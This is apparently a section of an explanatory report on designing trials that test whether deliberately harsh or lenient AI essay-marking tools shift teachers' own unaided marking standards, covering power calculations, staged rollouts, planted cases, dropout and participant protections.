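The marks on the first 20 essays show each teacher's standard before any tool could affect it. Teachers mark these essays before they learn which group they are in, so their expectations about the AI can't influence the marks.

Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in strictness and experience. It also helps with newly qualified teachers, who may have no settled standard for a before-and-after comparison, because researchers can compare those who had the harsh tool with those who had the lenient one.

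The no-AI group marks just as many essays over the same six weeks. If practice or end-of-term tiredness makes people stricter, this group will get stricter too.

In the unaided tests, teachers grade new essays, so they can't copy the tool's scores. Those scores may still be fresh in their minds at the first test, so another test follows a month later. If the groups differ at first but not a month later, the tools had a real effect that faded within a month.

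The trial has two AIs because, with only the harsh one, we couldn't tell why teachers who used it became stricter than those who didn't. They might have adopted its standard. But if they had been too generous to begin with, they might just have become more accurate, perhaps because seeing a second score made them read more closely.

Adding a second group of teachers who use a lenient AI makes it possible to tell whether teachers are adopting their tool's standard or only marking more accurately. The right marks are the same for both groups, so if teachers are only becoming more accurate, both groups should move in the same direction. If they are adopting their tool's standard, the groups should move apart. Comparing the groups also cancels out any effect the tools share, such as the novelty of working with an AI.

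This comparison doesn't depend on the panel being right. A trial that used the Durham physics essays, on which the markers hardly agreed, could still show two groups of teachers diverging in how they mark.

Riedl and colleagues used the same logic when they randomly assigned people to a warm or a formal chatbot. They also checked whether people engaged equally with the two versions, and found no significant difference (p = 0.40). A marking trial needs the same check, because teachers might stop looking at scores from a tool that annoys them.

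### The main comparison

The trial's main result is the difference between how much the two AI groups changed:

carry-over = (*L*₂ − *L*₁) − (*H*₂ − *H*₁)

*L*₁ and *L*₂ are the lenient group's average unaided marks before and after the six weeks, and *H*₁ and *H*₂ are the harsh group's. The table shows an invented result.

| Group | Average mark before | Average mark after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
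| No AI | 5.8 | 5.7 | −0.1 |
| Lenient AI | 5.8 | 5.9 | +0.1 |
| Harsh AI | 5.8 | 5.5 | −0.3 |

Carry-over, the gap that opened between the teachers, is 0.1 − (−0.3) = 0.4 marks. This is a fifth of the two-mark gap between the tools' scores.

The no-AI group helps to interpret the result, though it isn't in the formula. Its marks fell by 0.1, perhaps because the second set of essays was slightly weaker. Without that comparison, the harsh tool would seem to have had three times as much influence as the lenient one, when each moved its users' marks by 0.2. The no-AI group would also show any change that both tools cause, such as less careful reading. If marks in both AI groups had fallen by 0.3, the formula would give zero, even though using a tool had made a difference.

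The results would count against spillover if teachers who had clearly used the tools showed a carry-over close to zero, with both AI groups changing about as much as the no-AI group. The confidence interval would also have to exclude any effect that matters. If the researchers decided in advance that 0.3 marks was the smallest such effect, an interval from −0.21 to 0.21 would be good evidence against spillover, while one from −0.11 to 0.31 would leave the question open, as the Metaculus study did. A clearly negative result would mean that teachers had reacted against their tools, which would be an influence but the opposite of adoption.

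Comparing a harsh tool with a lenient one tests only the threshold. To test the weights, the researchers would need one AI that favours argument and another that favours polish, both giving the same average score. Half of the test essays would be smooth but thin, and the other half clever but awkward. In the formula, the researchers would replace each teacher's overall average mark with her average for the smooth essays minus her average for the clever ones.

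This version is closer to what worries people about AI marking, but it is harder to run. If a teacher's marks vary randomly from essay to essay, the difference between two averages of ten marks has twice the random error of one average of twenty, so she would have to mark more essays. In either version, adding a few short stories that neither AI scores would test for generalisation with little extra work.

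### How many teachers would it take?

The number of teachers needed in each group depends on the size of the effect the researchers want to detect:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3² = 174.2

The 1.96 corresponds to testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The 0.3 is the size of that effect in standard deviations of teachers' average marks. If that standard deviation is one mark, the trial could detect a carry-over of 0.3 marks, or 15% of the gap between the tools. This seems a reasonable target, since the judgments of people who assessed moving dots with a biased algorithm shifted about 20% of the way toward its answers.

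So each group needs about 175 teachers if they are all independent of each other. But teachers in the same school share mark schemes and meetings, so ten teachers from one school provide less information than ten from different schools. The *intraclass correlation* measures this as the share of the total variation that lies between schools. With ten teachers per school and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the researchers have to multiply the sample by a *design effect*:

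design effect = 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45

That gives about 253 teachers, or 26 schools, in each group. The whole trial would need 78 schools and 780 teachers. The table shows how the numbers change under other assumptions.

| Teachers per school | Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Teachers per group | Schools per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 253 | 26 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 332 | 34 |
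| 4 | 0.05 | 1.15 | 201 | 51 |

The design in the last row may be the most realistic. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-week trial with 259 science teachers from 68 English schools. Teachers in half of the schools planned lessons with ChatGPT, and those in the other half planned without generative AI.

Accounting for differences measured before the trial can also reduce the number of schools needed. In their study plan, Roy and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.7 between each teacher's workload before and after the trial began. If marks were correlated as strongly, the first 20 essays would account for about half (0.7²) of the variation among teachers in the same school. With ten teachers per school, the marking trial would then need about 18 schools per group instead of 26, or 20 if one in ten dropped out.

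Recruiting only one teacher from each school would also reduce the sample needed, because it removes the design effect. The planned trial of fair and harsh assistants in the AEA RCT Registry randomises teachers individually, but each teacher completes only a single online survey. Keeping volunteers from scattered schools in a study for six weeks would be harder.

The main difficulty is time. Each teacher marks 120 essays, which takes 20 hours at ten minutes each. A team without enough time could drop the no-AI group and still calculate carry-over, but it could no longer detect changes that both tools cause.

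### Rolling a tool out in stages

An employer is unlikely to give staff a deliberately harsh tool, and may not want to withhold a useful one for long. The employer can still give staff the tool in stages, in random order, and compare those who have it with those still waiting.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes an experiment at Alibaba with an AI assistant for customer service. The company randomly divided 5,940 new agents into two groups. For four weeks in early 2024, the assistant showed suggested replies to 2,895 of them, while the other 3,045 worked without it. The day after the four weeks ended, everyone got the assistant.

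To test for spillover, Alibaba could have asked both groups to judge some replies without AI in the last week of the trial. Once everyone had the assistant, there was no comparison group left, so researchers can use a rollout like this to test for effects after a few weeks but not after a year.

Some rollouts have more stages. In a *stepped-wedge* trial, groups switch to the new tool on successive dates. Consultant360 summarises one such trial, of software that drafts doctors' notes, in *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Researchers who use this design have to compare groups on the same date or adjust for time, because AI use is higher in the later months, which may also differ in other ways.

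The key assumption is that the tool doesn't affect people who are still waiting for it. A worker is no longer a clean comparison if she hears how a colleague's assistant phrases apologies, or if she changes her own replies because she expects to get the tool soon.

### Encouraging people to use it

If everyone already has the tool, researchers can encourage a random half of the staff to use it more. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), which funds trials in English schools and colleges, plans to do this in 2027. According to the EEF's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend*, some college departments will get a short guide to planning lessons with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The others will carry on as usual and get the guide when the trial ends.

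That trial will measure planning time and the quality of lesson materials. A marking trial could use the same design and estimate the effect of using the tool by dividing one difference by another:

effect of use = difference in average marks ÷ difference in share of staff using the tool

Suppose encouragement raises the share of teachers who use a marking tool from 40% to 60%, and the encouraged group's unaided marks are 0.06 higher. The estimated effect is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 0.3 marks, for teachers who used the tool only because of the encouragement. Detecting a difference of 0.06 takes 25 times as many people as detecting 0.3, or about 4,400 in each group before allowing for the grouping of teachers within schools. Weak encouragement is therefore of little use except in very large organisations.

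The calculation assumes that encouragement affects people's marks only by getting them to use the tool. A guide that also explained what makes a good essay would break this assumption, because teachers could learn from it without opening the tool.

Employers can encourage use more strongly by giving only some people a licence. Dillon and Jaffe (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, analysed an experiment in which Microsoft and 66 large firms gave randomly chosen workers access to Copilot. Those workers were free to ignore it, and the others could use chatbots such as ChatGPT. A companion paper, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), also estimated the effect on regular users by comparing them with similar workers who had no access. This comparison further assumes that the similar workers would also have become regular users if given access.

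A third possibility is to vary how people use the tool. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. all had Copilot, but only some pairs had to follow a structured way of working with it. An employer could have a random half of its staff judge each case before seeing the AI's answer, then test everyone without the AI. This would show whether one way of working causes more carry-over than the other, but not how much carry-over the tool causes overall.

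The Gap researchers used a language model to grade employees' documents. A test for spillover shouldn't rely on an AI grader alone, because people who had moved towards an AI's standard might score higher for that reason.

### When the tool disappears

Outages and bans remove a tool from everyone at once, so researchers can test how people do their ordinary work without it. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) used Italy's sudden ban on ChatGPT to study programmers on GitHub, a site where they share code. The ban had no systematic effect on the overall output of more experienced programmers, and small negative effects on their routine tasks. However, programmers could still use other AI tools, because the ban covered only ChatGPT.

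Researchers can also test spillover by taking AI tools away for a planned period. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), knowledge workers went without language models for four days and kept diaries. The study did not measure their standards, but an employer could do so by saving the decisions staff make during an outage and having independent judges review them.

This approach assumes that the tool becomes unavailable for reasons unrelated to the cases people are judging. If the tool crashes because it is the busiest week of the year, the staff will also be rushed and tired. They may also put off the hardest cases until the tool returns.

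Even with a perfectly timed outage, researchers need a comparison, such as a branch that never had the tool or records of the same people's decisions from before they used it.

### Planting cases with known answers

Unlike the classroom trial, all these workplace designs use only one tool, so researchers can't tell whether people are moving towards the tool's standard or towards the truth. They can find out by planting some cases that the tool tends to get wrong and whose right answers they know.

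Researchers can measure how often people follow a tool's wrong answers by planting cases it usually gets wrong in their normal work. To test whether people have begun to make the same mistakes on their own, researchers can turn the tool off for those cases. For this second test, a company that sorts insurance claims could mix 20 old claims into each month's work and have the tool display "not assessed" on those 20.

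Goulas and colleagues planned the first kind of test in their registered survey. They would make the AI's suggested grade wrong for some pieces of work, to see whether teachers could accept good advice and reject bad. For the second kind, they would have needed to add pieces similar to the ones with wrong suggestions, but with no suggested grade.

Planted cases work only if staff can't recognise them and the correct answers don't come from the tool or its users. The second condition is harder to meet than it looks, because a company that uses last year's decisions as the correct answers might be relying on people who had already adopted the tool's standards.

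### Private chatbots and tools that nobody uses

Teachers in the no-AI group may use a chatbot anyway. Roy and colleagues' study plan cites a November 2023 poll in which 42% of teachers already used generative AI for schoolwork. The researchers asked teachers about their AI use in weekly diaries and counted those in the no-AI group as compliant only if they reported no use in ten weeks.

Teachers' private use of AI matters less when the main comparison is between a harsh AI and a lenient one. Teachers in both groups are equally likely to consult ChatGPT at home, so this may shrink the difference between the groups but shouldn't create one. Private use is a bigger problem for the no-AI group, because the marks those teachers give may move towards ChatGPT's standard while the researchers treat them as unaffected.

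The opposite problem is that people may hardly use the tool. EEF's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* reports a ten-week trial in which 81% of the teachers tried the tool at least once, but used it for only about 7% of lessons in an average week. If teachers saw a suggested score on only 7% of their essays, it would be unsurprising to find no carry-over. The classroom trial avoids this by giving every teacher 60 essays with the score already on the page. In a workplace, researchers should record how often each person sees the tool's output.

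The researchers should first compare the groups as they were assigned, whether or not people followed their tool. If they left out teachers who ignored the harsh tool, the remaining teachers in that group might be those who found its marks reasonable from the start.

### Colleagues who influence each other

If a school gave the harsh tool to one teacher and the lenient tool to another, the two might discuss their marks at a department meeting and settle on something in between, and the trial would underestimate carry-over. Roy and colleagues considered randomising individual teachers but chose schools instead, because teachers who plan lessons together might share what they got from ChatGPT. The planned Copilot trial will randomise departments within colleges, and will pay each college £100 if the teachers who get the guide don't share it.

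These steps limit the influence between colleagues but don't measure it, although it is also a form of spillover. *Two-stage randomisation* can both limit and measure it. The researchers first randomly assign each school to the harsh tool, the lenient tool or no tool. In schools with a tool, they then randomly choose half of the teachers to use it.

The formula for carry-over still applies to the teachers who have a tool. Applying it to their colleagues who don't gives the spillover between people. If the difference between harsh and lenient schools were 0.4 marks among the users and 0.1 among the other teachers, the tools would have influenced the teachers who never saw them a quarter as much as the users.

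With five users in each school instead of ten, the design effect falls to 1.2, but each group needs 42 schools instead of 26 to detect the same carry-over. Detecting an effect on colleagues half that size would take about four times as many schools. The design assumes that schools don't influence each other, which could be false if several belong to one organisation and standardise their marking together.

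### People who refuse to work without AI

Dropout can ruin an unaided test if the people who rely most on AI leave. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. It paid 57 experienced developers $50 an hour to work on their own projects, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks where AI wasn't allowed.

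In a marking trial, teachers who had come to depend on the tool might likewise skip the test they have to take without it. If they were also the ones who had adopted its standard, the remaining teachers' results would make the tool look harmless. METR's list of alternatives includes shorter, more intense experiments, possibly with higher pay, and fixed tasks instead of ones people choose. The marking trial already uses fixed tasks, and it could hold back most of each teacher's payment until she finishes the last test.

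Unequal dropout is worse. If more teachers quit the harsh group because the tool annoys them, those who stay will be the ones who don't mind harsh marks. The researchers should compare dropout between the groups, then repeat the analysis on the pessimistic assumption that no one who left had changed. If carry-over disappears under that assumption, they should report that the result is fragile.

### Updates to the model

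An AI company may change its model during a trial. After Roy and colleagues began their study, OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users limited access to a newer model, GPT-4o. In a marking trial, such a change could alter the AI's marking standard halfway through.

In the classroom trial, the AI's standard can't change partway through, because the researchers prepare every score in advance. Employers who use a live product should record each score it gives and which version produced it. They could also have each new version score the same 50 old cases. If the average score or the weight given to each criterion changes, the researchers know that staff have seen two standards and can analyse the periods separately.

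### Knowing that it is a test

Comparing a harsh AI tool with a lenient one rules out most rival explanations, but it doesn't stop people from trying to please the researchers. A teacher who has seen six weeks of harsh scores may guess that the researchers want her to mark harshly.

The researchers could present the later essays as a separate exercise, run by people who don't know which tool each teacher had. They could also pay a bonus for marks close to the panel's, so that a teacher who marked harshly only to please the researchers would expect to earn less. Asking for some judgements in a form other than marks would help to rule out anchoring on the scale. At the end, they should ask everyone what they thought the study was about and check whether those who guessed correctly account for the result.

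In a workplace, planted cases among the ordinary ones are the best protection, because staff don't know which decisions count as the test.

### Protecting pupils, patients and staff

No pupil's real grade should depend on a deliberately biased AI. The harsh tool in the classroom trial takes a mark off every essay, so a pupil whose work deserves a five could fail because of a random draw. The researchers would know the score was wrong, and the pupil would gain nothing from it. The researchers couldn't rely on the teacher to correct it, since teachers in the Greek experiment left much of a harsh error uncorrected.

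*AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) describes a university course in which 11 teaching assistants saw an AI tool's draft feedback on a piece of work only after they had graded it, even though the tool was meant to help. The teaching assistants and participating students had all consented. This order protects the grade on that piece of work, but if carry-over occurs, a draft could still affect how a teaching assistant grades the next one.

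Using archived essays leaves a similar gap in the protection of current pupils. A teacher might mark old essays with the harsh tool on Tuesday evening and her own class's work on Wednesday. The risk to her pupils grows with the amount of carry-over, so the researchers can't assume the pupils are safe just because the tool isn't used on their work. During the trial, a colleague who isn't taking part should mark anything that counts towards a pupil's final result.

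Consent is also awkward, because telling teachers beforehand that their tool is harsh would defeat the purpose of the trial. They should still be told that its scores may be wrong and that the researchers will explain everything later. That warning may itself reduce carry-over, as warnings seemed to do in the tissue-sample experiments, so the effect measured in the trial could be smaller than in a school that introduced a tool without any warning. The wording must at least be the same for both AI groups.

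Workplace staff need different protections. They may feel unable to refuse a study their employer runs, so the results shouldn't affect anyone's pay or appraisal. The employer can tell them that some cases are tests without revealing which. In a hospital, planted cases mustn't delay the care of real patients, and taking away a tool that catches cancers could do serious harm. Testing hospital staff on old scans outside their shifts would be safer.

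At the end of the classroom trial, the researchers have to undo any change they have caused in the teachers' marking. Debriefing the teachers may not be enough, since it didn't work in the autocomplete experiments. The teachers should also mark a set of essays, seeing the panel's mark after each one, until their own marks no longer lean toward the tool's.

But the researchers can't do this until after the final test, so for a month teachers may be marking by a standard they picked up from the AI. Scheduling that month in the summer holiday would solve most of the problem, because teachers would have no work to mark.
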